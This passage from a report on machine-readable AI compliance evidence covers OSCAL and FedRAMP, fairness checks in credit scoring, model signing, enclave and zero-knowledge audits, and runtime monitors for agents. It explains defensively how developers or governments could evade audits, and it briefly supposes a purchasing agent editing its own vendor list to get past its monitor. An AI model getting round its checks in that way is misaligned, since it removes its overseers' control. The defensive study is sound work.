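OSCAL Foundation's *Model Reference Documentation* adds an eighth model, which maps the controls in one catalogue to those in another.

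Identifiers link the files, so an auditor who sees the missing record in the results can trace it back to the test, the part of the system responsible and the original control. NIST says this kind of automation can shorten audits from months to minutes, but the best-known programme to adopt OSCAL provides little evidence for that figure, because hardly any of its applicants used the format.

### FedRAMP in 2026

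FedRAMP is the US government programme that assesses the security of cloud services so that federal agencies can reuse the results. Under its traditional route, Rev5, providers explain in prose how they implement a long list of NIST controls. A newer route, 20x, relies more on automated checks.

FedRAMP helped NIST start OSCAL. A timeline in OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026) dates the first submissions in the format to 2022 and has the entry "OSCAL Shut Down" for 2025. That year, FedRAMP processed more than 100 Rev5 authorisations and received no submissions in OSCAL. Agencies could not use OSCAL files, so providers had little reason to write them, which in turn gave agencies little reason to buy tools for the format.

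In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed deadlines to end this deadlock. New Rev5 applicants would have had to submit machine-readable packages from 30 September 2026, and existing providers that failed to switch would have lost their certification a year later. Most commenters had serious concerns about the complexity of the change. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026), published in March, therefore limited the full requirement to Class D, the most demanding of four classes, with expected dates of May 2027 for new applicants and November 2027 for existing services. Other Rev5 providers can supply most of their material as semi-structured text, though no longer in Word or Excel. FedRAMP left industry to build the necessary software, because building it itself would have required several times its budget.

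The final rules came out on 24 June 2026 and, according to FedScoop, become mandatory on 1 January 2027. They are machine-readable, and only that version is authoritative, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). OSCAL is no longer the central format. Where a rule has a schema, FedRAMP (2026) requires providers to supply JSON files that validate against its own schema. OSCAL remains mainly on the customers' side, where FedRAMP (2026) requires agencies' compliance tools to read and produce both OSCAL and JSON.

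FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) describes the replacement for the system security plan. For each rule, the provider explains how it complies, why its approach is appropriate and how it knows the approach is working, and an independent assessor checks the last two points. 20x services also report on Key Security Indicators, which are security outcomes such as restricting network traffic. Class C services need at least two automated checks for each indicator and must supply up to a year of daily measurements. Class D services need at least four checks. FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full Class C certification under 20x on 2 November, so it is too early to say whether these checks find more problems than the old documents.

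FedRAMP's January proposal cited a 1990 NIST review of federal security plans. The reviewers could not tell whether the plans were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". Converting such a plan to JSON would not make it more useful, so FedRAMP encourages providers to replace prose with "deterministic telemetry", meaning reproducible data that a program collects directly from the system, such as its current network settings. Text from a generative AI model does not qualify, even if it fits the schema.

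### Sixteen properties for AI

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAL to AI. Cilla Ugarte founded Venturalítica, which develops the open-source software described in the paper, and so has an interest in the approach. The other three work at Carlos III University in Madrid. The four chose OSCAL partly because, they write, FedRAMP mandates it for all authorisations, but FedRAMP's own figures contradict this. A better reason is that tools for checking and converting OSCAL files already exist. A single file can also refer to controls from the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, so a company need not document the same check three times.

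An OSCAL control has an identifier, a description and a list of properties. The paper adds 16 properties:

- Four define the check: the metric, the comparison operator, the threshold and the severity of a failure.
- Five set out how the check operates: the phase of the system's life, the target (data, model or whole system), the method, the period it covers and the response to a failure.
- Four link the control to a risk, a treatment for that risk, a company policy and an objective.
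- Three record why the threshold is defensible: a justification, a criterion for accepting the remaining risk, and a reference to any consultation with stakeholders.

One of the paper's controls checks training data for a gender gap:

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Metric | Disparate impact |
| Operator | At least |
| Threshold | 0.8 |
| Threshold justification | EEOC four-fifths rule (1978) |
| Severity | High |
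| Phase | Training |
| Response to a failure | Block |
| Risk and treatment | R-042 and T-017 |

A training run with such controls goes like this:

1. A compliance officer writes the controls in a file and stores it with the model's code, under version control.
2. The developer adds two commands to the training script. One starts the recording of evidence, and the other names the data and the file of controls.
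3. The software finds each metric in a library of 104 functions, calculates it and compares the result with the threshold. It checks the data before training and the model's predictions afterwards.
4. Seven probes collect evidence during the run. Among other things, they record hashes of the data and the trained model, a list of the software packages, the hardware, and which library functions the script called.
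5. The software saves the outcome as an OSCAL results file. For each failure, it also opens an item in a plan of action and links it to the risk.

In "monitor" mode, the software only logs a failure. In "warn" mode, it also alerts the developer, and in "block" mode, it stops the run at the failing control. A developer could change "block" to "warn", but the version history would normally show who made the change and when.

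OSCAL tools ignore properties they do not recognise, so the new files work with existing software. But an auditor's program could accept a file and display the control's description while ignoring the threshold.

The team tried the software on two systems. One marks 105 anatomical structures on CT scans, using a model that the team downloaded rather than trained. The software produced 37 rows of results, broken down by patients' age and gender. The paper omits the scores and thresholds, so this test shows that the software can handle a very different kind of model, but not whether the model was good enough for patients.

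### Credit scoring with five controls

The other system predicts whether a loan applicant is a good or bad credit risk. The team used a public German dataset of 1,000 people, 700 of them good risks and 300 bad. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of facts about a person into a probability.

| Stage | Control | Result | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
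| Before training | Smaller class ÷ larger class | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Before training | Gender ratio | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Before training | Age ratio | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | Minimum 0.70 | Pass |
| After training | Gender difference | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

The two ratios work like New York City's impact ratio, while the gender difference subtracts one group's rate from the other's.

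Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also report a breakdown that does not match the gender ratio in the table. It gives a "positive rate" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. These percentages must be rates of bad credit, because the rate for the whole dataset has to lie between the rates for women and men. The 30% rate of bad credit does, but the 70% rate of good credit does not. The percentages also correspond to 109 of the 310 women and 191 of the 690 men, which adds up to the 300 bad risks.

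The rates of good credit are therefore 64.84% for women and 72.32% for men, and their ratio is about 0.90. The same 1,000 people can pass or fail, depending on the outcome that the program counts:

| Calculation | Women | Men | Ratio | Verdict at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad credit, lower rate ÷ higher rate | 35.16% | 27.68% | 0.787 | Fail |
| Good credit, lower rate ÷ higher rate | 64.84% | 72.32% | 0.90 | Pass |
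| Bad credit, women ÷ men | 35.16% | 27.68% | 1.27 | Pass |
| Gender ratio in the paper's results | Not given | Not given | 0.818 | Pass |

The third calculation would be the most misleading in practice, because the ratio would rise further above the threshold as more women fell into the bad group. The paper does not explain the figure of 0.818, which may come from part of the data, such as the training portion.

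None of the 16 properties specifies which outcome is favourable or which group's rate to divide by the other's. Those choices depend on the metric's code or how a developer calls it, so two companies could use the same control and get opposite verdicts. Adding another property could fix this particular problem.

The choice of data matters too. Ratios calculated before training describe past borrowers, and a model can widen or narrow the gap it finds in their records. The team narrowed it by giving each person in the training data a weight:

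*w* = *P*(*g*) × *P*(*y*) ÷ *P*(*g*, *y*)

Here *P*(*g*) is the share of people of that gender, *P*(*y*) the share with that credit outcome, and *P*(*g*, *y*) the share with both. In the full dataset, women with bad credit make up 10.9% of people. If gender and credit were unrelated, they would make up 0.31 × 0.30, or 9.3%, so each of these women gets a weight of 0.093 ÷ 0.109, about 0.85. Each man with bad credit gets a weight of about 1.08. After weighting, the rate of bad credit is 30% for both genders. The model trained with these weights gave women and men favourable predictions at nearly the same rate, with a difference of 0.012.

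The accuracy threshold is so weak that a lender could meet, or very nearly meet, both controls on the model without assessing anyone's credit. A program that approved every applicant would be right about the 700 good risks, so it would score 0.70, exactly the pass mark, and its gender difference would be zero.

The paper gives no reason for the age ratio's threshold of 0.50, although one of its new properties is meant for recording such reasons. There could be a good reason, such as young people having had less time to build a credit history. The paper justifies the gender threshold with the four-fifths rule, but that rule was written for hiring in the United States, and the paper doesn't explain why it suits European loans or why age deserves a more lenient threshold.

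A result of 0.286 fails at either 0.50 or 0.80, so the choice of threshold made no difference in this run. It could matter after a partial repair, since a ratio of 0.60 would pass at 0.50 and fail at 0.80. Which outcome is measured may also matter. If 10% of older applicants and 35% of younger ones are bad risks, the ratio of those rates is 0.286, which fails at both thresholds, but the ratio of the good-credit rates is 65 ÷ 90, or 0.72, which passes at 0.50.

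In "block" mode, the age failure would have stopped the run before training. The team evidently used a milder setting, because it went on to train the model. The weights corrected only for gender, so the age gap remained, and the plan of action still had one open item. This record is useful because, in a report written by hand, the team could have presented the four passes and left out the failure.

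### Checks on a graph of evidence

*Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (Sharma and Kunkel, 2026) presents a design that starts from legal obligations instead of metrics. A person writes each obligation, such as the requirement that every decision have an explanation, as a short structured record, and a compiler turns the record into a check. The same record always produces the same check. For each decision, the AI service produces a graph that links the decision to its explanation, its log entry and the model that made it. A profile selects which checks to run on the graph, so a company could apply different rules in different countries without changing the service.

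The authors tested two prototypes on a program that divides computing time between research groups. They wrote seven cases by hand, some with deliberate faults, and ran 24 combinations of case and profile. The checks found the faults they were meant to find, with median times between about 15 and 62 milliseconds. A decision without an explanation failed the profile for the EU and passed those for the United States and China, but the authors wrote these profiles, so the result does not settle what the law in each place requires. They also wrote both the faults and the checks, so the test shows that the software works as designed, not that it would find violations in a real service. They warn that a check that looks for the wrong type of entry can find nothing to examine and therefore report no violation.

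Their fairness check, which they call illustrative, calculates the gap between two groups as a share of the larger amount:

gap = |*a* − *b*| ÷ max(*a*, *b*)

If one group gets 1,000 hours and another gets 700, the gap is 0.30. The check compares this gap with a threshold it reads from the same graph, which the service under test supplies. With this allocation, the service would fail if the declared threshold were 0.20 and pass if it were 0.40.

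### Proven rules and disputed scores

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) uses executable rules to assess security. An assessor looks at specified files in a project's code repository and scores each control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The rules turn these scores into a feasibility level, also from 0 to 3, for each of 54 attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. If an essential defence is missing, the attack gets the highest level.

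The study then used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to prove that the rules behave sensibly. The solver found no counterexample to any of 302 statements, such as that every combination of scores leads to a result and that strengthening a control never makes an attack look easier. Ordinary testing could hardly establish this, because the study's 15 controls allow more than a billion combinations of scores.

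The proofs don't show whether the scores are right. When a second assessor scored two projects from the same files, the two assessors agreed on 18 of 30 scores. Eleven of the 12 disagreements were by one level. In the other, one assessor gave KServe, a tool for running AI models, a 0 for vulnerability scanning and the other gave it a 2. Huang and colleagues expect such differences to have little effect on the overall results, but several of the differences were between 0 and 1, and a 0 can be enough to raise an attack to the highest level.

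The evaluation covered five open-source projects. The authors added an automatic list of software components and an automatic security scan to copies of two of them. In each project, one technique out of 54 moved to the lowest level. The effect is small, but anyone can trace it to particular files.

Changing the policy that links defences to controls had a larger effect. Under the original policy, 19 techniques had the highest feasibility level for KServe. Under a strict policy, in which a defence is only as strong as the weakest control linked to it, all 54 techniques reached the highest level for all five projects. They stayed there after a simulated improvement of up to eight controls, so the strict policy could not distinguish careful projects from careless ones.

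### Better thresholds and trustworthy evidence

These designs make some of an assessor's work much easier. A customer could compare the same control across 50 products without reading 50 differently organised reports. Evidence can also be recent. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues complain that auditors often receive material that is six months old, but FedRAMP already requires applicants to check the contents of their package within the seven days before they submit it. When a check fails, the links show which risk it concerns and whether anyone has planned a repair.

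A program can reject a file with an empty justification field, but it cannot determine whether the four-fifths rule justifies a threshold in lending. If a regulator or standards body chose the outcomes, data and thresholds for credit scoring, it could publish them as an OSCAL catalogue, and providers could run the same checks the next day. Without such a catalogue, each provider sets its own threshold for passing, and the format makes that threshold look official.

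Evidence can be valid against the schema and still be false. In the credit-scoring example, the developer's own computer calculates and stores the results, and someone could change 0.286 to 0.826 in the results file without making it invalid. Someone could also run the checks on one model and deploy another. An auditor could detect the switch from the recorded hash, but only if they could compare it with the model in use. FedRAMP addresses this problem by holding providers responsible for the accuracy of their files and, for most certifications, requiring an independent assessment. An auditor who does not want to trust the developer needs a signature or attestation made with a key that the developer does not control.

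## Proving which model was tested

The credit-scoring software in the last section recorded a hash of the trained model, but on the developer's own computer. An outsider who wants to rely on a test report needs to know that the tested model is the one on offer and that nobody changed the result afterwards. Methods for proving this differ in what they keep secret, whom the outsider has to trust, and how much they cost.

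### Signed model files

A model is a set of files. The largest contain the weights, the numbers that training produces, often billions of them. Smaller files contain the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the short units (tokens) that the model processes. As in the logging test for the hiring system, a tester can put the hash of each file in the report so that others can check whether their own copies match.

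A hash does not show who made the files, so developers can add a digital signature. The Open Source Security Foundation, known as OpenSSF, has published a common format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. A program hashes every file that belongs to the model, which can include datasets as well as weights.
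2. The program writes the hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. The developer signs the whole manifest with a private key and publishes the signature as a separate file, so the model files stay as they were.
4. The recipient's program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the developer's public key.

If the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine this year's weights with last year's configuration and every signature would still be valid. A single signature over the manifest prevents this.

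How much a signature reveals about the signer depends on the key. The specification allows company certificates and keys with no name attached. A third option is Sigstore, a signing service that links a signature to an account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how the recipient states which identity should have signed the model, so a valid signature from anyone else fails the check. IBM signs its Granite models and tells users which IBM address to expect, though it still calls the feature experimental.

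OpenSSF points out that the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it, so the files change hands at least once. A signature lets the recipient detect whether the files were changed on the way, but a developer can sign a model that nobody has tested. To connect a test to the model, the tester would have to sign a report that contains the hash of the manifest the developer signed. Any change to the files produces a new manifest, whether someone corrects a typing error in the configuration or retrains the whole model, so a person has to decide whether the old test results still apply.

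These checks require the files, but many companies sell access to a model over the internet and keep the weights on their own servers, so customers cannot hash them.

### Secret models and secret tests

An outside auditor of such a model can send test questions through the provider's ordinary interface, but cannot see which model answers them. The provider also receives the questions, which may end up in its training data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. If the auditor asks for the weights instead, the provider risks losing its most valuable property. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the usual arrangements protect auditors' secrets particularly badly.

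A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can protect both sides. It is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the owner of the machine cannot read what is inside. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running there. Trask and colleagues explain why an outsider can believe that statement:

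- The manufacturer builds unique secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
- When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The attestation contains all these hashes, which engineers call measurements.
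- The software above the chip's own firmware is public, and compiling it always gives exactly the same file. An outsider can therefore compile it and compare the hash. Without this property, the outsider would know that the enclave runs some fixed program, but not which one.
- The outsider sends a fresh random number that the attestation has to include, which stops anyone from reusing an old attestation.

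### An audit inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit procedure on this technology. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test data and on the audit code, the program that asks the questions and scores the answers. The audit then goes like this:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image, creates a pair of keys and publishes an attestation that contains the public key.
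2. The developer checks the attestation and encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
3. The auditor does the same with the audit code and the test data.
4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the audit code on the model. It does this in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither the model nor the audit code can tamper with the rest of the software.
5. The audit code produces one aggregate result, such as a percentage.
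6. The enclave hashes the weights, the audit code and the data, signs an attestation that links these hashes to the result, publishes it in a public log and shuts down.

This setup hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor. Releasing only one number limits what could leak, but it also prevents anyone from reading the individual failures to see what went wrong.

The final command in the paper's pseudocode signs the hashes but not the result, which the enclave publishes separately. An implementer who copied that command literally would get an attestation that proves which audit took place but does not protect the result.

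For their prototype, Schnabl and colleagues used Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. These run on ordinary processors (CPUs), not the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions; XSum, which asks for summaries of news articles; and ToxicChat, which tests whether users can provoke toxic answers.

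| | CPU with enclave | CPU without enclave | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's own figure of 21.7 matches the comparison between a GPU and a CPU without an enclave. Most of the difference comes from the CPU, since adding the enclave raised the price only by a factor of 2.2. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclaves on GPUs could reduce the total overhead to a factor of about five.

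The prototype also tested a slightly different model from the one Meta released. To fit the weights into the enclave's memory, the team had to quantise them, storing each number less precisely, in 4 bits. Quantising changes the model's hash, so an enclave first quantises the weights and signs both the old and new hashes. This proves that the quantised model comes from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The toxicity rates were close, but the share of correct answers was 7.5 points lower than on the GPU, where the model ran with more precise weights and different settings. An auditor would have to decide for each benchmark whether the quantised model is a fair substitute.

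### A proprietary model and a closed benchmark

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had used enclaves to let outsiders test one of its models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The enclave included an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with built-in support for enclaves. PySyft, software developed by the nonprofit OpenMined, coordinated the tests. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the research institute AVERI ran unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own prompts.

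In principle, both sides should read every program before it runs in the enclave. But Google's code for running the model and an evaluator's code for scoring answers may contain trade secrets, so Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. The enclave restricts the hidden parts to approved functions that can't send data out, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers.

The GPU removes most of the computing overhead. Trask and colleagues put the remaining overhead at under 5%, citing a 2023 article by Apsey and colleagues on NVIDIA's hardware. People's time may matter more. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that an earlier trial between Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute took 28 minutes from start to finish. Moving the files and computing took only 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to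 run, although the model was the small, public GPT-2 and the dataset had five rows.

The two tests in 2026 protected real secrets, but they left the evaluators somewhat exposed. The security argument depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturers not colluding. Google owned both the model and the cloud in these tests, so the evaluators' prompts were safe only if the manufacturers would not help Google and the public software had no serious flaws. A cloud company with no stake in the result would have made the arrangement more convincing. It is also unclear whether the method can scale to the largest models, which need many GPUs at once. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that enclaves could not yet span several GPUs.

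NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. A standard could then require an attestation as evidence, much as FIPS 140-3 requires a report from an accredited laboratory.

### If the hardware fails

Researchers have repeatedly broken hardware protections of this kind, including those of leading manufacturers. Trask and colleagues, who support enclaves, point out that an attestation includes the version of the chip's firmware, so a user can refuse any version with known flaws. They also compare enclaves with current practice, in which evaluators rely on contracts and promises not to keep logs and have no technical protection.

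Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each of two technologies has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the other. Someone who accepts a result only if both attestations agree could be deceived if both technologies are broken, which has a probability of 0.25%. But the weights and test questions are now in both enclaves, so they could leak if either technology is broken, which has a probability of 9.75%.

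These replies are reasonable for a commercial audit, where a developer would need considerable skill to cheat and would lose its reputation if caught. They are weaker when a government might cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the record of hardware security features "mixed at best" and notes that manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself after production. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

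### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing another party that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Here the statement is that a particular model gets a particular score on a particular test, and the secret is the model's weights. The proof does not depend on a chip manufacturer.

The newest system is by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*. The score is usually the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text:

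loss = −Σ log *p*(next token | previous tokens)

Suppose that a model gives the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Its loss is −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8), or about 2.3. A model that had predicted all three with certainty would have a loss of zero. The procedure is as follows:

1. The auditor chooses the type of score and the range that counts as a pass.
2. The developer publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them.
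3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model, reports the score and produces a proof that the committed weights lead to it.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is within the range.

The order of the steps prevents two kinds of cheating described in earlier sections. The auditor sets the pass mark before seeing a score, and the developer cannot adjust the model to the test because the adjusted weights would not match the commitment.

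For example, a developer might claim to have specialised a model in biomedicine. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which such training reduced the average loss on biomedical texts from 1.32 to 0.99, so an auditor might require a loss below 1.1. They acknowledge that choosing the range for a new task requires separate test data.

The weights and all intermediate calculations stay hidden, but the model's general design does not. The developer also sees the test texts, so the auditor needs new ones for every audit, whereas a test that runs in an enclave can stay secret and be reused.

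Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for a 512-token text on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds on a model with 13 billion. For the smaller models, the developer also needs a few minutes to compute the commitment, but only once per model. The auditor can check a proof in less than half a second. Earlier systems handled far smaller models. Kaizen, from 2024, took 882 seconds for a network with 10 million weights, but it had the harder task of proving that the developer had carried out one step of training correctly.

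The new proof times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial inputs, so nobody has yet shown how long a complete proof for a real audit takes. Each time also covers only one text. If each of 500 texts needed its own proof, the proofs for a model with 1.1 billion weights would take more than seven hours. And the proof is about a copy of the model with rounded weights, so it raises the same question of substitution as the quantised Llama.

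| | Signed files | Audit in an enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the weights stay hidden from the auditor? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the test stay hidden from the developer? | Yes, if the auditor runs it | Yes | No |
| Whom must an outsider trust? | The signer and the tester | The chip manufacturer and whoever checked the software | Nobody, if the cryptography and the program are sound |
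| Extra cost | Very small | Under 5% on a GPU; about 48 times the GPU price in the CPU prototype | About 1 to 2 minutes per text, for models far smaller than the largest |

Enclaves are the more practical choice for now, particularly for safety tests. In a test such as ToxicChat, the model writes an answer and a second program judges it. Liang and colleagues' safety check would instead measure something like the probability the model assigns to a refusal the auditor wrote. This is easier to prove, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would write by itself.

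### What a valid attestation establishes

A valid attestation of an audit supports one claim, that audit code with hash *c*, run on genuine hardware and applied to weights with hash *m* and test data with hash *d*, gave the result *r*. If the hardware and the public software are sound, neither the developer nor the auditor could have altered *r* or swapped the model.

The statement is equally true if the test is useless. An auditor could load ten harmless questions and obtain a valid attestation of a score of 100%. The public would see only the hash of the questions and could not judge their quality from it, so the regulator's review of the test beforehand is essential. Even a careful benchmark has limits. AVERI took its prompts from an MLCommons benchmark. Its page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, explains that a good grade indicates risk no higher than that of a set of reference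 models, "not that it is risk free". The benchmark also uses other AI models to decide which answers are violations, and the attested score would include their mistakes.

An attestation also does not show how many other tests took place. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that one leading company tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best score. An enclave would have confirmed that score as genuine. The public log would reveal the other tests if the rules required every run to appear in it.

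### From the tested model to the served model

After a successful audit, a provider could still run a cheaper or less cautious model for its customers. Schnabl and colleagues therefore extend their procedure to everyday use. A second enclave downloads the attestation of the audit and loads the provider's model. If the model's hash differs from that of the audited model, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise, the user checks the enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted question. The enclave returns the answer with a new attestation that links the question, the answer, the model and the audit result.

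A user who receives a harmful answer could use this record to prove to a regulator that the audited model produced the answer. The operator of a self-driving car could use a similar record to prove which model was driving when an accident happened. Signed records can also cover an AI agent's actions.

However, the provider has to run its whole service in enclaves. At the prototype's speed, an answer of 200 tokens would take nearly two minutes, so in practice the service would need GPUs. Zero-knowledge proofs are an alternative. Liang and colleagues describe earlier systems, such as zkLLM and zkGPT, that prove that a committed model gave a particular answer, but the provider has to compute a proof for every answer it wants to certify.

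A matching hash also covers only what the enclave hashed. If that was only the weights, a company could give an audited model new instructions to prefer applicants from certain universities, and the hash would still match. To rule this out, the hash would have to cover the weights, the instructions, the settings and any filters, and the auditor would have to test them together.

### When the provider may lie about its computing

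Attestations can prove that something ran, but not that nothing else did. A developer could put one model through every audit and secretly train or run another. Baker and colleagues consider this problem for international agreements, where a government may be determined to conceal violations. They divide the task into four claims, all of which an inspector has to verify:

| Claim | How a government or company could cheat | Possible checks |
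|---|---|---|
| It did the computing it declared | Submit false records | Records signed by the AI chips; repeating random parts of the work |
| The declared computing follows the rules | Declare a forbidden model openly and hope that nobody notices | Safety tests on the declared models |
| Its known data centres did nothing else | Run a secret model on spare capacity | Devices that monitor network traffic or power use |
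| It has no hidden data centres | Build one in secret | Tracking chips from the factory onwards; intelligence work |

The attestations in this section help with the first two claims. The third requires accounting for the data centre's chip-hours. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If its owner declares work that needs 18 million, the remaining 3.6 million could run 1,667 chips for the whole period. The owner may say those chips were idle, and an inspector could test this by comparing the power the data centre used with the power the declared work should have needed.

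An inspector who distrusts the chips could repeat parts of the declared work on a separate, jointly guarded cluster. The inspector would supply and secure the machines so that the results are reliable, and the inspected party would control what information leaves the building so that its models stay secret.

A rational cheat would target whichever of the four claims is hardest to check, so excellent attestations achieve little if hidden data centres are easy to build. Baker and colleagues report that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies, and they expect cheats could probably get around the technical checks until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower protections and staff interviews could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

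Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Smaller uses could fall within a power meter's margin of error, and monitoring them would intrude on many more companies and even on consumers' devices. An ordinary hiring service would fall far below that threshold, so its customers would have to rely on attestations for the answers they receive and on the law for everything else.

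## Checking AI agents against rules while they run

An attested audit shows how a model performed on a test, but a company that lets a model act on its behalf also needs to control what the model does in daily use. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as functions that send an email, look up a customer or place an order. Each use of a tool passes through ordinary software, so the company can check each action before it takes effect.

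### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor is a program that makes this check. Suppose an agent that buys office supplies wants to order chairs for €4,200:

1. The model requests the order by naming a tool and giving the details: the vendor's number, the goods and the price. The request goes to the monitor instead of the purchasing system.
2. The monitor collects the facts its rules need, such as the list of approved vendors and the agent's earlier orders.
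3. It evaluates each rule over the requested action and the history so far.
4. It allows the action, refuses it or passes it to a person.
5. It writes a record of the request, the facts, the rules and the decision.

A monitor examines every action that passes through it, while a test before release covers only a sample of situations. However, many requirements cannot be turned into rules that a monitor can evaluate.

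### Five requirements for a purchasing agent

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding which requirements a monitor can enforce. A requirement is suitable if the relevant facts are available before the action, the rule is precise and needs little ethical judgement, and correcting the action afterwards would be too late. Koch applies these criteria to five requirements for a purchasing agent. The example makes the limits of enforcement clear, though the paper reports no experiment.

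The agent may send purchase orders only to approved vendors. Koch rates this as highly enforceable and breaks it into seven fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The purchasing agent |
| Action | Create a purchase order |
| What it affects | A vendor record |
| Condition | The vendor is on the approved list |
| Decision | Allow or refuse |
| Evidence | A signed record of the decision |
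| Owner | The purchasing department |

The monitor only has to look up a number in a list. The agent must not be able to edit that list, or it could approve a vendor and then order from it.

The rule that purchases above €5,000 need a person's approval is also highly enforceable, because the price is in the request. Koch chose the amount as an illustration, and neither ISO nor NIST prescribes one. Checking each order separately would let the agent buy €8,000 of chairs in two orders of €4,000. The monitor can prevent this by adding up all orders to the same vendor over 30 days. But then a routine weekly delivery costing €1,500 would need approval in the fourth week, when the total reached €6,000.

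A monitor can enforce limits on access before the agent acts, such as the rule that the agent may use only the systems it needs for purchasing. Deciding which systems it needs takes judgement, but a person can do that before the agent starts, for example by giving it passwords for the vendor catalogue and none for the payroll. Every request then includes the name of the system the agent is trying to use, so the monitor only has to compare that name with a list.

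The agent's ranking of suppliers should be "fair, explainable, and contestable", a requirement that Koch rates as poorly enforceable. A request to rank five suppliers has no field that shows whether the result is unfair, and a bias against small firms might appear only after hundreds of rankings. People also disagree about how to weigh price against reliability, and a supplier can contest a ranking only once it exists. Koch therefore assigns this requirement to the design of the ranking method, regular audits and human review of exceptions. A company could write a precise substitute, such as a ban on ranking the same supplier first three times in a row, but that rule would penalise a supplier that was the best each time.

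Finally, every action that changes something must be attributable and replayable. The monitor can enforce attribution by blocking any action it cannot record. Someone has to try reconstructing events from the records to find out whether they are good enough for replay.

### Writing the limits in a file

A company with many agents needs a consistent way to write such rules. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a structured file that accompanies a deployed agent, much as an OSCAL file accompanies a system's security controls. Each rule names an actor, an action, an object, a condition and one of three effects. The paper's example for an agent that makes bank payments in Britain includes these rules:

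| Effect | Condition |
|---|---|
| Allow | The customer has passed the identity check, the risk score is below 0.70, the device's trust score is at least 0.5, there is no sanctions match, the amount is at most £2,000, and the payee is not new |
| Ask a person | The risk score is at least 0.70, or the payee is new and the amount is at least £1,000, or the device's trust score is below 0.5, or the location does not match, or screening of the payee gives a borderline result |
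| Refuse | The customer has not passed the identity check, or there is a sanctions match, a suspected money-laundering account or a failed tamper check |

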